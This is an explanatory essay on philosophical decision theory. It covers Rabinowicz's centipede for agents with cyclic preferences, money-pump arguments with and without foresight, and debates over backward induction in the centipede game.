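# Wlodek Rabinowicz's centipede for agents with cyclic preferences, and his defence of backward induction

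## Cyclic preferences, the money pump and the reply from foresight

Wlodek Rabinowicz, professor emeritus of practical philosophy at Lund University in Sweden, lists sequential choice, the theory of decisions made one after another, among his research areas on his university page, *Wlodek Rabinowicz*. Rabinowicz (2001), in *A centipede for intransitive preferrers*, describes a short series of choices in which an agent with cyclic preferences defeats her own ends, even though she knows what is coming and plans for it. An earlier version appeared under the same title in a Lund University volume in 2000. He aims to show that looking ahead cannot protect such an agent from this, and to do so without the controversial assumption about her trust in her own future rationality that an earlier example of his needed.

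### How preferences can run in a circle

An agent has cyclic preferences if her strict preferences run in a circle. In the simplest case, she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. This is written A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A, where X ≻ Y means that she would pick X if she had to choose between the two, and that she is not indifferent between them. Such preferences are also intransitive, which explains the title of the 2001 paper. Transitivity requires that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, but this agent prefers C to A.

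Rabinowicz argues in *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) that a person need not be confused to have cyclic preferences, which arise quite naturally when someone compares options two at a time and in several respects. One of his examples, from a 1987 paper by Schumm, involves three boxes of Christmas tree ornaments, each holding one red, one blue and one green ball. The agent has favourite shades of each colour, but she can tell two shades apart only if they differ enough.

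Take the red balls. She likes the red in box C better than the red in box A. The red in box B lies between them, so close to both that she cannot distinguish it from either. The blue and green balls follow the same pattern, with the boxes in different positions. When she compares the boxes in pairs, this is what she sees:

| Boxes compared | Red balls | Blue balls | Green balls | Box she prefers |
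|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | look the same | look the same | A's is nicer | A |
| B and C | look the same | B's is nicer | look the same | B |
| C and A | C's is nicer | look the same | look the same | C |

Her rule is to prefer one box to another if it is better in at least one respect and, as far as she can tell, equal in all the others. The rule is hard to fault, and she applies it correctly each time, but she ends up with the cyclic preferences A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A.

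The respects need not be colours. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) describes a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference that a single lump of sugar makes. When two cups taste alike, she prefers the one with less sugar, so she prefers one lump to two and two lumps to three. But she has a sweet tooth and can taste the difference between one lump and three, so she prefers three lumps to one.

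Preferences can also form a cycle if an agent prefers whichever of two options is better in most respects. Rabinowicz gives an example with a hundred options and a hundred respects. Ninety-nine respects favour each option over the one before it, and ninety-nine also favour the first option over the last. Majority counting is a more questionable rule than the one for the ornaments, but Rabinowicz does not need it, because Schumm's boxes already produce a cycle.

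### The standard money pump

The usual argument against cyclic preferences is that other people could make money from anyone who has them. Suppose the agent owns A. Let A− be A minus a sum of money small enough that she still prefers A− to B. If she prefers A to B, some such sum should exist, though it may be tiny. She prefers A to A− because the only difference is the money she has lost. Since she prefers C to A, she also prefers C to A−.

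An exploiter now makes her three offers, one after another:

1. He offers her C in exchange for A. She prefers C to A, so she accepts.
2. He offers her B in exchange for C. She prefers B to C, so she accepts.
3. He offers her A in exchange for B, for a small payment. She prefers A− to B, so she accepts.

She now has A− and could have kept A for nothing. This is a money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent when offered, after which she has paid for what she could have kept for free. In older presentations, she pays for every trade, but Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) note in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* that one payment is enough.

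The example goes back to a 1955 paper by Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes, who credited it to Norman Dalkey. Gustafsson retells it as the story of a corrupt dean. A candidate prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, because the small difference in pay does not outweigh the prestige. For the same reason, he prefers the associate professorship to an assistant professorship at $6,000. But he prefers the assistant professorship to the full professorship, because the difference in pay is then large enough to outweigh the prestige. The dean takes a $20 bribe for each change of contract. After three changes, the candidate has his original offer back and is $60 poorer, and the dean can start again.

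The orthodox view, as Rabinowicz calls it, is that an agent with cyclic preferences can be exploited in this way, and that this vulnerability proves her preferences irrational. He came to accept the first claim but continued to doubt the second. The dispute over foresight is about whether she can be exploited.

### What foresight changes

In the story so far, the agent treats every offer as if it were the only one she will ever get. Frederic Schick objected in 1986 that such an agent "need not act as if he wore blinders". Once she sees where the trades lead, she can turn one down and stop the pump.

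A defender of the money pump might reply that the agent does not know about the later offers. But then her loss is no evidence against her preferences, because anyone can lose money to a trader who knows more. A buyer who pays too much for a car because the seller kept quiet about a faulty gearbox has not been irrational. Rabinowicz concludes that an argument of this kind has to show that the agent does badly by her own standards, given the information she has. She must therefore know at least as much as the exploiter, including his plan if he has a definite one. In this debate, foresight means that she knows the whole series of offers in advance and takes it into account.

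The standard way for her to take it into account is backward induction, also called sophisticated choice. It uses a decision tree, a diagram of all the ways the series can go, in which each point where she must choose is a choice node. She starts at the last node and works out what she would choose there, which is easy because nothing comes after it. She then moves back one node, treats her later choice as settled, and works out which move leads to the better final result. She repeats this until she reaches the first node. More exactly, the backward-induction move at any node is the one that would be best if she made backward-induction moves at every later node.

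In the standard money pump, refusing an offer ends the series, so there are three nodes, one for each offer. The agent reasons backward from the last node.

**Node 3.** She holds B and can have A−. She prefers A− to B, so she would accept.

At node 2, she holds C and can trade it for B. She has worked out that she would then trade B for A−, so accepting leads to A−, while refusing leaves her with C. She prefers C to A−, so she would refuse.

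At node 1, she holds A and is offered C. If she takes C, she will keep it, because she would refuse the next offer. She prefers C to A, so she accepts.

She makes the one trade that improves her position and then stops, so she ends with C and pays nothing. This differs slightly from what one might have expected from Schick's remark, which is that she would send the exploiter away at the start.

Rabinowicz shows that she is equally safe in longer pumps of this type, with any number of options in the cycle, any number of rounds and a payment at each trade. She correctly predicts where the first trade will lead, and makes it only if she prefers that final result to what she already has. She also never goes all the way round. If she traded for a full round or more, she would finish with some item from the cycle, having paid for at least as many trades as there are items in it. But she would have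 held that same item earlier, during the first round, when she had paid less, and could have kept it by refusing the next offer. She would have foreseen this and refused.

In the 1990s, foresight looked like a good defence against the money pump. Edward McClennen argued in 1990 that an agent who reasons backward escapes the pump, and Rabinowicz argued the same in 1995.

### A pump with repeated offers

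In the autumn of 1997 Rabinowicz found a pump that the defence does not stop. In the standard pump the exploiter gives up as soon as the agent refuses an offer. In the new one he persists, making the same offer again at the next stage. The agent knows that there are exactly three stages. His offer depends only on what she holds at the time: C if she has A, B if she has C, and A− if she has B.

So her final holding depends only on how many times she trades. With no trades she keeps A. One trade gives her C, two give her B, and three give her A−. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz's tree has seven choice nodes: one at the first stage, two at the second and four at the third. She again reasons backward from the last stage.

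**Stage three** is the last offer, so she only has to compare what she holds with what she can get. She will trade B for A−, C for B, and A for C, so she accepts at all four nodes.

At stage two, she has C if she accepted the first offer and A if she refused it. If she has C, accepting gives her B now and A− after the last trade, while refusing leaves her with C now and B after the last trade. She prefers A− to B, so she accepts. If she has A, accepting gives her C and then B, while refusing leaves her with A and then gives her C. She prefers B to C, so she accepts in this case too.

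At stage one, she has A. If she accepts, she gets C, then trades C for B and B for A−. If she refuses, she still has A at stage two, trades it for C, and then trades C for B. So her choice is between A− and B, and she accepts because she prefers A−.

She makes all three trades and pays for what she could have kept for free, even though she foresaw this from the beginning. Tom Dougherty retells the story with an ice-cream seller in *A Deluxe Money Pump* (2014) and identifies what has changed. The foresight reply depended on the assumption that an agent who refuses the first trade keeps what she has. Here refusing does not secure A, because she can predict that she will trade at the later stages anyway. Refusing only makes her finish one step earlier in the circle, with something she likes less than what the next step would give her.

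Rabinowicz proves by mathematical induction that the same reasoning covers pumps of any length, again with a payment at each trade. At the last stage she accepts, as before. Take any earlier stage, with *m* stages after it, and suppose we have shown that she would accept at all of those whatever she does now. If she has made *k* trades so far, she will end up with *k* + *m* + 1 trades if she accepts and *k* + *m* if she refuses. The extra trade takes her to the next item in the cycle, which she prefers even after the extra payment, so she accepts. Repeating this step takes us back to the first offer. The proof works only if the payment is small enough never to reverse her preference, however many payments she has already made. How she would choose among all the options at once makes no difference, because her choice at each node is between only two final results.

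Both pumps assume that the agent knows her preferences, that they are stable (she has the same ones at every node and expects to), and that they contain no ties. The last assumption is needed because backward induction in its simple form does not determine which move an agent makes when she is indifferent between two.

Stability is the assumption that critics have questioned most often, because people are surely allowed to change their minds. Gustafsson agrees, but replies that this does not help to defend cyclic preferences, because if the agent has to give them up to avoid the loss, the argument against them has succeeded. That seems right about exploitation. Rabinowicz and Gustafsson disagree on the separate question of whether the loss shows that she is irrational.

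A harder problem is whether the agent is entitled to reason backward at all. She accepts the first offer because she thinks that if she refused it, she would accept the other two and finish with B. If she thought she would accept only one of them, she would expect to finish with C, which she prefers to A−, and she would refuse the first offer. So the result depends on her being confident that she would choose rationally after refusing the first offer, even though that refusal is irrational by the same reasoning. Rabinowicz returns to the pump in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind* (2014) and grants that many people would find this too much to assume.

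## When backward induction can be defended: the centipede game

Game theorists have argued about this kind of confidence since the late 1980s. Their usual example is the centipede game, which Robert Rosenthal introduced in 1981. Two players, Ann and Bob, take turns. Whoever has the turn can stop, which ends the game, or pass, which hands the turn to the other player. At the last node, passing ends the game too. The name comes from the diagram of the game, a long line with a leg for every chance to stop. The game theorist Robert Aumann (1998), in *On the Centipede Game*, uses the following payoffs, shown here for a game of four moves:

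| How the game ends | Ann gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| Ann stops at node 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Bob stops at node 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Ann stops at node 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Bob stops at node 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Bob passes at node 4 | 6 | 5 |

If Ann passes at node 1 and Bob then stops, she gets 1 less than if she had stopped herself. If Bob passes too, she can stop on her next turn and get 2 more. Bob faces the same risk and the same possible gain at node 2.

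Suppose that both players know the game and care only about their own payoffs. At node 4, Bob would stop, because he prefers 6 to 5. At node 3, Ann would therefore expect 3 from passing, and she would stop because that gives her 4. At node 2, Bob would expect 3 from passing and 4 from stopping, so he would stop. At node 1, Ann therefore expects 1 from passing and 2 from stopping. She stops at once, so she gets 2 and Bob gets 1.

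Both would have done better if they had reached node 3, whatever happened after that. The longer the game, the more they give up. With a hundred moves, passing to the end would give them 102 and 101, but under backward induction Ann still stops immediately.

### The standard objection

Ken Binmore, Philip Reny, Cristina Bicchieri, and Philip Pettit and Robert Sugden all criticised this reasoning between 1987 and 1989. Rabinowicz (1998), in *Grappling With the Centipede*, combines their criticisms into what he calls the standard objection. To make the predictions that backward induction needs, the players must apparently expect two things:

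1. Every player would act rationally at every node, even at nodes that only irrational play could reach.
2. Every player would remain confident of this at every node, whatever had happened earlier in the game.

The confidence described in point 2 is robust trust in rationality, meaning trust that would survive any evidence of past irrational moves. Both expectations seem unreasonable, because a player who has made a long series of irrational moves may have become less disposed to act rationally, and anyone who has watched her has reason to expect more irrational moves. Rabinowicz considers the loss of confidence in other players the more important problem.

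By backward induction, Bob should stop at node 2 because Ann would stop at node 3. But if rational players follow backward induction, Ann has already moved irrationally by passing at node 1, so Bob may wonder whether she will pass again at node 3. By passing he risks 1 to gain 2, so he should pass if he thinks the chance that she will pass again is greater than one in three.

Ann can foresee this. If she thinks it likely enough that her pass would make Bob doubt her, she has a good reason to pass at node 1, and the move recommended by backward induction is the wrong one. Reny drew this conclusion, as *Checkmate* (Levitt, List and Sadoff 2009) explains. Even if the players start with a common belief in each other's rationality, that belief cannot survive a pass at node 1, so they need not follow backward induction afterwards, and passing at node 1 can be rational.

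How serious this objection is depends partly on the length of the game. Rabinowicz points out that it doesn't apply to the standard money pump, because only the last node lies off the path that backward induction prescribes, and the agent needs no predictions to choose there. He also thinks that in other short problems, an agent who starts with a firm belief in her own rationality could dismiss a deviation or two as isolated mistakes. This is much harder to believe in a long game such as a hundred-move centipede, where Ann has passed twenty-five times by node 50.

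### Games in which the prescribed move ends play

Rabinowicz defends backward induction for BI-terminating games, in which the players can do without robust trust. He does not try to show that such trust is reasonable. A game is BI-terminating if, at every choice node, the move that backward induction prescribes ends the game. The centipede game is BI-terminating because backward induction prescribes stopping at every node.

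Rabinowicz argues that in these games it is enough to assume that a player at any node that rational moves can reach is rational, and trusts that she and the others will be rational at any later such node. After an irrational move, anything may happen. The players may become confused, fall into bad habits or stop trusting each other altogether.

The proof is short. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) restated it for a single agent, adapting an earlier version from Broome and Rabinowicz's *Backwards induction in the centipede game* (1999). Here it is for two players and three moves. The payoffs are the same as before, except that the game now ends after node 3, and if Ann passes there, she gets 3 and Bob gets 6.

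Suppose Ann could rationally pass at node 1. If she does, Bob has seen no irrational move by node 2. He is still rational, and he still trusts Ann to be rational at any later node that rational moves can reach.

Suppose also that Bob could rationally pass at node 2. Then rational moves can reach node 3, so he expects Ann to be rational there. She would stop, because she prefers 4 to 3, and Bob would get 3. But he can get 4 by stopping at node 2, so passing would not be rational for him, which contradicts our supposition about Bob.

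So if Ann could rationally pass at node 1, Bob would stop at node 2. Ann can work this out, and she then expects 1 from passing and 2 from stopping. Therefore she could not rationally pass.

The standard objection concerns how Bob would react if Ann passed irrationally. The proof doesn't depend on that reaction, because it starts from the supposition that her pass is rational, in which case Bob would have no reason to lose confidence in her.

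One might object that even if the proof shows that passing is irrational, stopping may be irrational too, so that Ann goes wrong whatever she does. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz reply that we can consistently suppose that stopping is rational. Stopping is clearly rational if Ann expects Bob to stop at node 2, and she may well expect this.

For longer games, Rabinowicz uses induction on the number of moves. In a one-move game, the player needs no predictions. For a longer BI-terminating game, he assumes the result holds for all shorter ones. If the opening player could rationally continue, doing so would leave a shorter BI-terminating game in which nobody had yet moved irrationally. The next player would therefore make the prescribed move and end it. The opening player can predict that outcome, and she prefers the one she gets by ending the game now, since otherwise backward induction would not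 prescribe ending it. So she could not rationally continue.

Broome and Rabinowicz conclude that the backward-induction argument is valid in centipede games and that the game will end at the first move. The induction works for any number of moves, so this holds even for a hundred-move centipede. *The Soritical Centipede* raises a doubt about such arguments. It presents a valid backward-induction argument for stopping at once, with highly plausible premises, but treats it as a case of the sorites paradox. In the classic version, taking one grain from a heap always seems to leave a heap, yet taking enough grains leaves none. If the comparison is right, it can be vague whether rationality requires a move.

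The defence does not extend to the money pump with repeated offers. Ann was comparing passing with stopping. By supposing that her pass was rational, we could predict what would follow it, and there was nothing to predict after a stop because stopping would end the game. In the pump, both accepting and refusing the first offer lead to further choices.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz show where the proof fails. Suppose the agent could rationally refuse the first offer. She would then go on choosing rationally, and they prove that she would finish with B. To get a contradiction, they would have to show that accepting would lead to A−, which she prefers to B. But accepting might be irrational, and in that case the weaker assumption allows no prediction about her later choices. She might finish with C. If she expects that, she is right to refuse, because she prefers B to C.

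The pump therefore needs an assumption about trust that the centipede does not. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz add that the weaker assumption can also be enough in a problem that is not BI-terminating, if the prescribed move would be better whatever the agent did afterwards.

### Aumann's two theorems

Aumann reached a similar result in the same year by a different method, which uses common knowledge. Players have common knowledge of something if they all know it, all know that they all know it, and so on. In 1995 he had proved that common knowledge of rationality leads to the backward-induction outcome in games of perfect information, where players move one at a time and see every earlier move. That theorem requires common knowledge of what Aumann calls substantive rationality, which means that each player would act rationally at all of his or her nodes, including those that the player knows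 the game will not reach.

Much of the criticism of the 1995 theorem concerned this requirement. Rabinowicz also rejected the argument. In *Backward induction in games* (2000), he says that Clausing's logical reconstruction of the argument makes very clear what is wrong with the argument.

The 1998 theorem requires only material rationality, meaning that players act rationally at the nodes they actually reach. Aumann notes that this does not guarantee the backward-induction outcome in every game of perfect information, but he proves that it does in the centipede. He considers the last node that play could reach if the players had common knowledge of material rationality at the start. Suppose this is node 3. Then Bob, at node 2, knows that play will not go past node 3, so if he passes, Ann will stop there and he will get 3. He could get 4 by stopping, so he would not pass, and play could not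 reach node 3. The same reasoning rules out every node after the first.

Like Rabinowicz's proof, this one does not depend on how anyone would behave after an irrational move. It does depend on judging each choice by what the player knows when making it. Aumann gives an example in which the theorem fails if we judge by what the players knew at the start. In the three-move game, Bob initially thinks that one of two things is true:

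- Ann will pass at node 1 and stop at node 3.
- Ann will stop at node 1, although she would pass at node 3 if she ever got there.

He plans to pass at node 2. This is better for him than stopping if Ann would pass at node 3, but worse if she would stop there. At the start he does not know which she would do, so he does not know of a better plan, and by that standard his pass is rational. But once the game reaches node 2, he knows that Ann did not stop at node 1. He can then work out that she will stop at node 3, so passing is plainly a mistake.

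### Binmore's dissent

Binmore, in *Rationality and Backward Induction*, accepts that conclusions like these follow from their premises, but thinks that the theorists have analysed the wrong model. A rational player keeps to the backward-induction path because of what would happen if she left it. But leaving it would be irrational, and the other players would be foolish to ignore this. An adequate model must therefore allow for irrational behaviour. Aumann insists that his 1995 conclusions do not cover what players would do off the path. Binmore replies that those conclusions then cannot explain why it is rational to stay on it.

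He illustrates this with the three-move centipede. The game has more than one Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only their own. In the backward-induction equilibrium, both players plan to stop at every node. In another, Ann still stops at node 1, but Bob plans to pass with probability 1/3 if he gets a turn. This plan does not lower Bob's payoff, because Ann stops before he gets a turn.

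With Aumann's payoffs, Ann can then expect ⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × 4 = 2 from passing, the same as she gets by stopping. She stops in this equilibrium, but passing would be equally rational. If she thought the probability of Bob passing was greater than ⅓, she ought to pass herself. Binmore argues that common knowledge of rationality gives no reason to dismiss this second equilibrium, and that it is the more interesting of the two.

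The criticism also applies to Rabinowicz's proof, because he concludes what Ann should do without considering how she thinks Bob would respond to a pass. A defender can answer that the weaker assumption limits what she can expect Bob to do. If she expected him to pass, passing would be her best move, and therefore rational. But then, by the assumption, Bob would keep his trust in her and stop. So Ann cannot accept the assumption and also expect him to pass.

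This answer keeps the proof valid, but the assumption looks more demanding than it did at first, because Bob must not mistake a rational pass for an irrational one even though he cannot see Ann's reasons. The assumption is easier to accept when a single agent makes all the choices, as in Rabinowicz's 2001 problem, because she knows why she made her earlier moves.

### Trust in future rationality as a premise

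Unlike Rabinowicz, some later theorists explicitly assume that players keep trusting each other's rationality whatever moves have been made. Andrés Perea's version of this assumption is common belief in future rationality. *A doxastic behavioral characterization of generalized backward induction* (Bonanno 2014) defines it to mean that the players are rational, always believe in their opponents' present and future rationality, believe that every opponent always believes the same about his or her own opponents, and so on.

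Bonanno uses a similar condition, but considers only the beliefs that players actually have when they move, so he does not need to describe what they would believe in situations that never arise. He proves that his condition leads to the outcomes of a general form of backward induction, which also covers games where players do not see every earlier move.

Battigalli and De Vito (2021), in *Beliefs, Plans, and Perceived Intentions in Dynamic Games*, explain how Bob could go on trusting Ann after a move he did not expect. They separate what a player plans from what she does. When Ann passes, Bob can think that she had a good plan, departed from it once, and will follow it from now on. For games of perfect information without relevant ties, they prove that if players plan optimally, believe, whatever has happened, that others will follow their plans from now on, and commonly believe all this,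 then they form the plans and beliefs that backward induction prescribes.

The idea resembles Reinhard Selten's "trembling hand" from 1975, which treats an unexpected move as a slip. Bob could instead reason by forward induction. He would then assume, if possible, that Ann passed on purpose as part of another rational plan, and use that plan to predict her next move. Battigalli and De Vito note that the two ways of reasoning can lead to entirely different strategies.

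It is easy to believe that a player slipped once, but not twenty-five times in a row. Rabinowicz's approach therefore has an advantage in long centipedes, since it does not require Bob to explain any irrational passes.

### How people play the game

Experiments on the centipede mostly bear on a more basic premise, that players care only about their own payoffs and start out trusting each other's rationality. In McKelvey and Palfrey's *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game* (1992), pairs of people took turns either claiming the larger share of a growing pile of money or passing. Only about 5% stopped at the first node. They suggest that passing early can be worthwhile if people think there is a small chance that their opponent is an altruist. Studies of chess players conflict. Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009), in *Field centipedes*, found that 69% stopped at the first node, including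 every Grandmaster. Levitt and colleagues ran the game with 102 pairs at two American tournaments, with payoffs rising from $4 and $1 to $256 and $64. Only 3.9% stopped at the first node, and none of the sixteen Grandmasters who moved first did so. The same players also tried a game in which they took turns adding small numbers to a total, and whoever reached 100 won $10. Backward reasoning solves this game whatever one thinks of one's opponent. Of the fifteen people who played it perfectly, ten moved first in the centipede and none of them stopped at the first node, which suggests that lack of skill was not why they passed. Passing there earned the first player $44.85 on average, instead of $4 for stopping. One Grandmaster guessed that his opponent was another chess player, explained "I can trust him. I will continue," and reached the final node.

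## The centipede for an agent with cyclic preferences

Rabinowicz's defence of backward induction does not cover his own money pump with repeated offers. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz point out that an agent who has refused the first offer may doubt her own rationality at the second stage, where she still holds A.

Suppose she suspects that refusing is becoming a habit. She thinks that if she accepts C now, she will trade it for B at the last stage, but that if she refuses again, she will also refuse the last offer and keep A. She prefers A to B, so she should refuse, although backward induction prescribes accepting.

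### Dougherty's criticism

Dougherty accuses Rabinowicz of overlooking this node. He quotes a passage from *Money Pump with Foresight* in which Rabinowicz argues that the standard objection does not affect "the short money pump", since only its last node lies off the path that backward induction prescribes. Dougherty replies that Rabinowicz "has made a slip", because the agent can also leave the path at the first stage and still have two choices to make.

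The sentence Dougherty quotes is about the standard money pump, and is true of it. Rabinowicz introduces the repeated offers only in the next section of his paper, but he says in a note that "these remarks" also apply to the new pump. Dougherty is right if the note was meant to cover the claim about the last node. But Rabinowicz may have meant only the remark that follows it, that an agent could dismiss a deviation or two as isolated mistakes, in which case he made no slip.

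Dougherty also reports Rabinowicz's answer to the criticism, which is that repeated irrationality, rather than a single mistake, tends to destroy trust, and the agent could have evidence of it only at the last stage. Dougherty replies, first, that a single bad move may be enough to make some agents doubt themselves, because they have little confidence in their rationality to begin with or have reason to think that isolated mistakes are unlikely. Second, the agent has to predict at the start what she would do after two irrational refusals. Two isolated mistakes in a row would be quite a coincidence. A better explanation would be that she is somewhat disposed to act irrationally, in which case she can't be sure that she would accept the last offer.

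Dougherty's first reply seems right. If the pump depends on the agent's confidence in herself, it works against only some agents with cyclic preferences.

### The 2001 problem

By then Rabinowicz had already described a problem that does not depend on this kind of confidence. In *A centipede for intransitive preferrers*, which he summarised in 2014, the agent again starts with A and knows that she can get up to three offers. This time the offers go round the circle in the opposite direction: B for A, then C for B, then A for C. Each would give her something she likes less than what she has, plus a reward too small to make up for the difference. The offers end as soon as she refuses one.

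If the reward is $10 each time, her preferences are:

A ≻ B + $10 ≻ C + $20 ≻ A + $30

She also prefers A + $30 to A, because the only difference is the money. She reasons backward from node 3:

| Node | She holds | Offer | Where accepting would lead | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | C + $20 | A + $30 | A + $30 | Refuse |
| 2 | B + $10 | C + $20 | C + $20, because she would refuse at node 3 | Refuse |
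| 1 | A | B + $10 | B + $10, because she would refuse at node 2 | Refuse |

She refuses the first offer and keeps A. If she had accepted all three, she would have A and $30.

Foresight makes no difference to her choice. A short-sighted agent who considered only the first offer would also refuse it, because she prefers A to B + $10. In the standard money pump, looking ahead saves the agent from a loss. Here she can see that the series ends with A and $30, but she also knows she would stop before the end.

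Backward induction prescribes refusing at every node, and every refusal ends the series, so the problem is BI-terminating. It has the same structure as the centipede game, except that one agent makes all the choices. The proof by contradiction therefore applies, with the same weak assumption about trust.

Suppose she could rationally accept the first offer. She would then still be rational at node 2. If she could rationally accept the second offer too, she would expect to refuse at node 3 and finish with C + $20. But she prefers B + $10, which she can get by refusing at node 2, so accepting the second offer would not be rational.

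If accepting the first offer were rational, she would therefore refuse the second and finish with B + $10. She can work this out at node 1, and she prefers A to B + $10, so accepting the first offer is not rational. She also cannot hope to keep accepting offers and collect the $30, because after a rational first move she would still refuse at node 2.

### Missed gains and sure losses

The agent in this problem finishes with what she had at the start, whereas the victim of a money pump finishes poorer. Rabinowicz wrote in 2014 that forgoing a sure benefit is "just as bad, one might say," as accepting a sure loss. But in 2020 Gustafsson and Rabinowicz granted only that forgoing sure benefits may be problematic, though they pointed out that it does not make anyone vulnerable to exploitation.

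Both statements can be true. The two cases look much the same by the agent's own standards, because in each she ends up with A when other choices would have given her A and more money. Whether we call the difference a loss or a missed gain depends on what she owned at the start. But exploitation requires somebody to profit at her expense, and nobody does when she turns down $30. The centipede therefore supports the claim that cyclic preferences can make an agent defeat her own ends, but not the orthodox claim that other people can make money from her.

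Foresight does help some agents who would otherwise miss a sure gain. Rabinowicz discusses an example by Adam Elga, in which an agent can buy two bets on a coin toss, one after the other. One pays 25 on heads and the other pays 25 on tails. Each costs 10, so buying both guarantees a profit of 5. The agent has no exact probability for heads, only a range from 0.2 to 0.8, and she judges every option by its lowest expected value within that range. By this rule, each bet on its own is worse than not betting, and Elga concluded that she would refuse both.

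Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich showed that she would buy both bets if she used backward induction. Once she had bought the first bet, she would buy the second, because that would make the profit certain. She can foresee this, so she buys the first. Backward induction does not help the agent with cyclic preferences in this way. Even if she had accepted two offers, she would refuse the third, because she prefers C + $20 to A + $30.

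### Two pumps without backward induction

In 2001 Rabinowicz still thought that exploiting an agent with cyclic preferences required a problem that was not BI-terminating. This was plausible because an agent who follows backward induction makes only one move in a BI-terminating problem, while the familiar pumps use several trades to return her to where she started. If he had been right, an argument for exploitation would have needed either stronger assumptions about trust or some other kind of reasoning. Two philosophers proposed pumps that do not rely on backward induction.

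*The Pragmatic Stance, Whither Dutch Books and Money Pumps?* (Cantwell 2002) is one source of a three-way pump. The agent first picks A, B or C. She then gets a single offer to swap her pick, for a small payment, for the item she prefers to it. She can swap B for A, C for B, or A for C. No more offers follow, so she accepts in every case, and pays for something she could have picked and kept for free.

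Gustafsson and Rabinowicz object that this is not clearly exploitation. The item she pays for need not be the one she had before the series began, so she may even finish better off than she started, and it is unclear who profits at her expense. This objection may not trouble Cantwell, who holds that only practical considerations can justify a method of making decisions. He also holds that preferences are unsound if they could lead to bad results in a relevantly similar situation, even one that never arises, so it should matter little to him whether there is an exploiter.

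In Dougherty's "deluxe" pump, the agent starts with one unit each of A, B and C. She is offered three trades: a unit of A for a unit of C, a unit of C for a unit of B, and a unit of B plus a small payment for a unit of A. Refusing one offer does not cancel the others. If she accepts all three, she ends up with one unit of each again, but less money.

Dougherty uses dominance reasoning, which recommends an option if it gives a better result whatever else happens. This is how it applies to the first offer, with a minus sign for the payment:

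| What she does later | If she accepts the first offer | If she refuses it |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts both later offers | A, B, C − | A, A, B − |
| Accepts only the second | B, B, C | A, B, B |
| Accepts only the third | A, C, C − | A, A, C − |
| Accepts neither | B, C, C | A, B, C |

In every row, accepting gives her a unit of C instead of a unit of A, and she prefers C. So she should accept whether or not she expects to be rational later. The same reasoning applies to the other two offers.

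This avoids the problem of trust, but Dougherty acknowledges that it makes the pump less general. The goods must come in units, and the agent's preferences between them must stay the same however many she has. He describes someone whose preferences between single pints of ice cream are cyclic but become transitive once that person has at least two pints. These preferences seem irrational to Dougherty, but the deluxe pump does not work against someone who has them. The pump also seems hard to apply to the professorships in the story of the corrupt dean, since nobody would start out with one of each.

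Dominance reasoning also requires that her current choice not affect her later ones. If accepting the first offer would cause her to accept the others, and refusing it would cause her to refuse them, she should compare the top left of the table with the bottom right. She would then refuse and keep her money. Dougherty thinks it is enough to assume that her choices do not change her preferences and that she always chooses based only on those preferences.

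Gustafsson and Rabinowicz disagree. They argue that one irrational choice might damage the agent's rationality, and that she might then perversely refuse a trade because she prefers to accept it. She would still be choosing on the basis of her preferences, but against them. So the deluxe pump does not entirely avoid the worry about how an irrational move might affect her. Dougherty presents his argument as a complement to Rabinowicz's, for anyone who finds dominance reasoning easier to accept than backward induction.

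### The Upfront Money Pump

Nearly twenty years after the centipede, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz found a pump that is BI-terminating, which refuted Rabinowicz's earlier view. They call it the Upfront Money Pump. The agent has A, and accepting any offer ends the series:

1. She can pay a small sum and keep A, which leaves her with A−.
2. If she refuses, she can trade A for B.
3. If she refuses again, she can trade A for C.

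At node 3 she would take C, because she prefers it to A. At node 2 she would therefore be choosing between B and C, and she would take B. At node 1 she is therefore choosing between A− and B. She prefers A−, so she pays at once, although she could have kept A for free by refusing all three times.

She accepts the first offer even though giving money away looks absurd. She knows that she would otherwise trade A for B at her next choice, and she pays to prevent that.

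Compared with the centipede, the Upfront Money Pump replaces a reward at the end with a payment at the beginning:

| | Centipede | Upfront Money Pump |
|---|---|---|
| Offers in order | B + $10, C + $20, A + $30 | A−, B, C |
| What ends the series | Refusing | Accepting |
| What she does | Refuses the first offer | Accepts the first offer |
| Where she finishes | A | A− |
| What she could have had | A + $30, by accepting every offer | A, by refusing every offer |

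The proof by contradiction works here too. If she could rationally refuse the first offer, she would still be rational at node 2 and would take B. But she prefers A− to B, so refusing is not rational. The proof has a clear advantage over the one for the pump with repeated offers, because it requires no assumption about how she would behave after an irrational move.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz extend the pump to cycles of any length. The exploiter first offers to let the agent keep X₁, the item she starts with, for a small payment. He then offers X₂, X₃ and so on through the cycle, ending with the item she prefers to X₁.

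They also show how to take a million dollars from her. Suppose that she would always pay one cent more for A than for B, for B than for C, and for C than for A, whatever the prices already were. The first offer is to keep A for $1,000,000.02. Each time she refuses, she gets another offer at a price one cent lower: B for $1,000,000.01, then C for $1,000,000.00, then A for $999,999.99, and so on until the last offer, C for $0.01. She prefers each offer to the next one, and she prefers the last one to refusing them all and keeping A for free. By backward induction, she should therefore take the first offer, and she loses more than a million dollars in a single trade.

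She would have to refuse 100,000,002 offers to keep her money. Because the problem is BI-terminating, the backward-induction argument does not require her to trust her own rationality after millions of irrational refusals, and Gustafsson and Rabinowicz can defend it by induction on the number of offers.

The assumption about prices is more doubtful, because someone close to ruin might no longer care about the difference between A and B. This limits how much the exploiter can take, but he can still take money from her. If her preferences are stable only up to a loss of about $500, he can start the series there.

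### Objections to the Upfront Money Pump

One can resist the pump by describing its outcomes more finely. The agent might prefer A− to B in general but hate paying for A when she could have kept it for free. She would then rank this particular version of A− below B, refuse the first offer and trade A for B at node 2. She would end up with B, which she generally likes less than A−, but she would have paid nothing.

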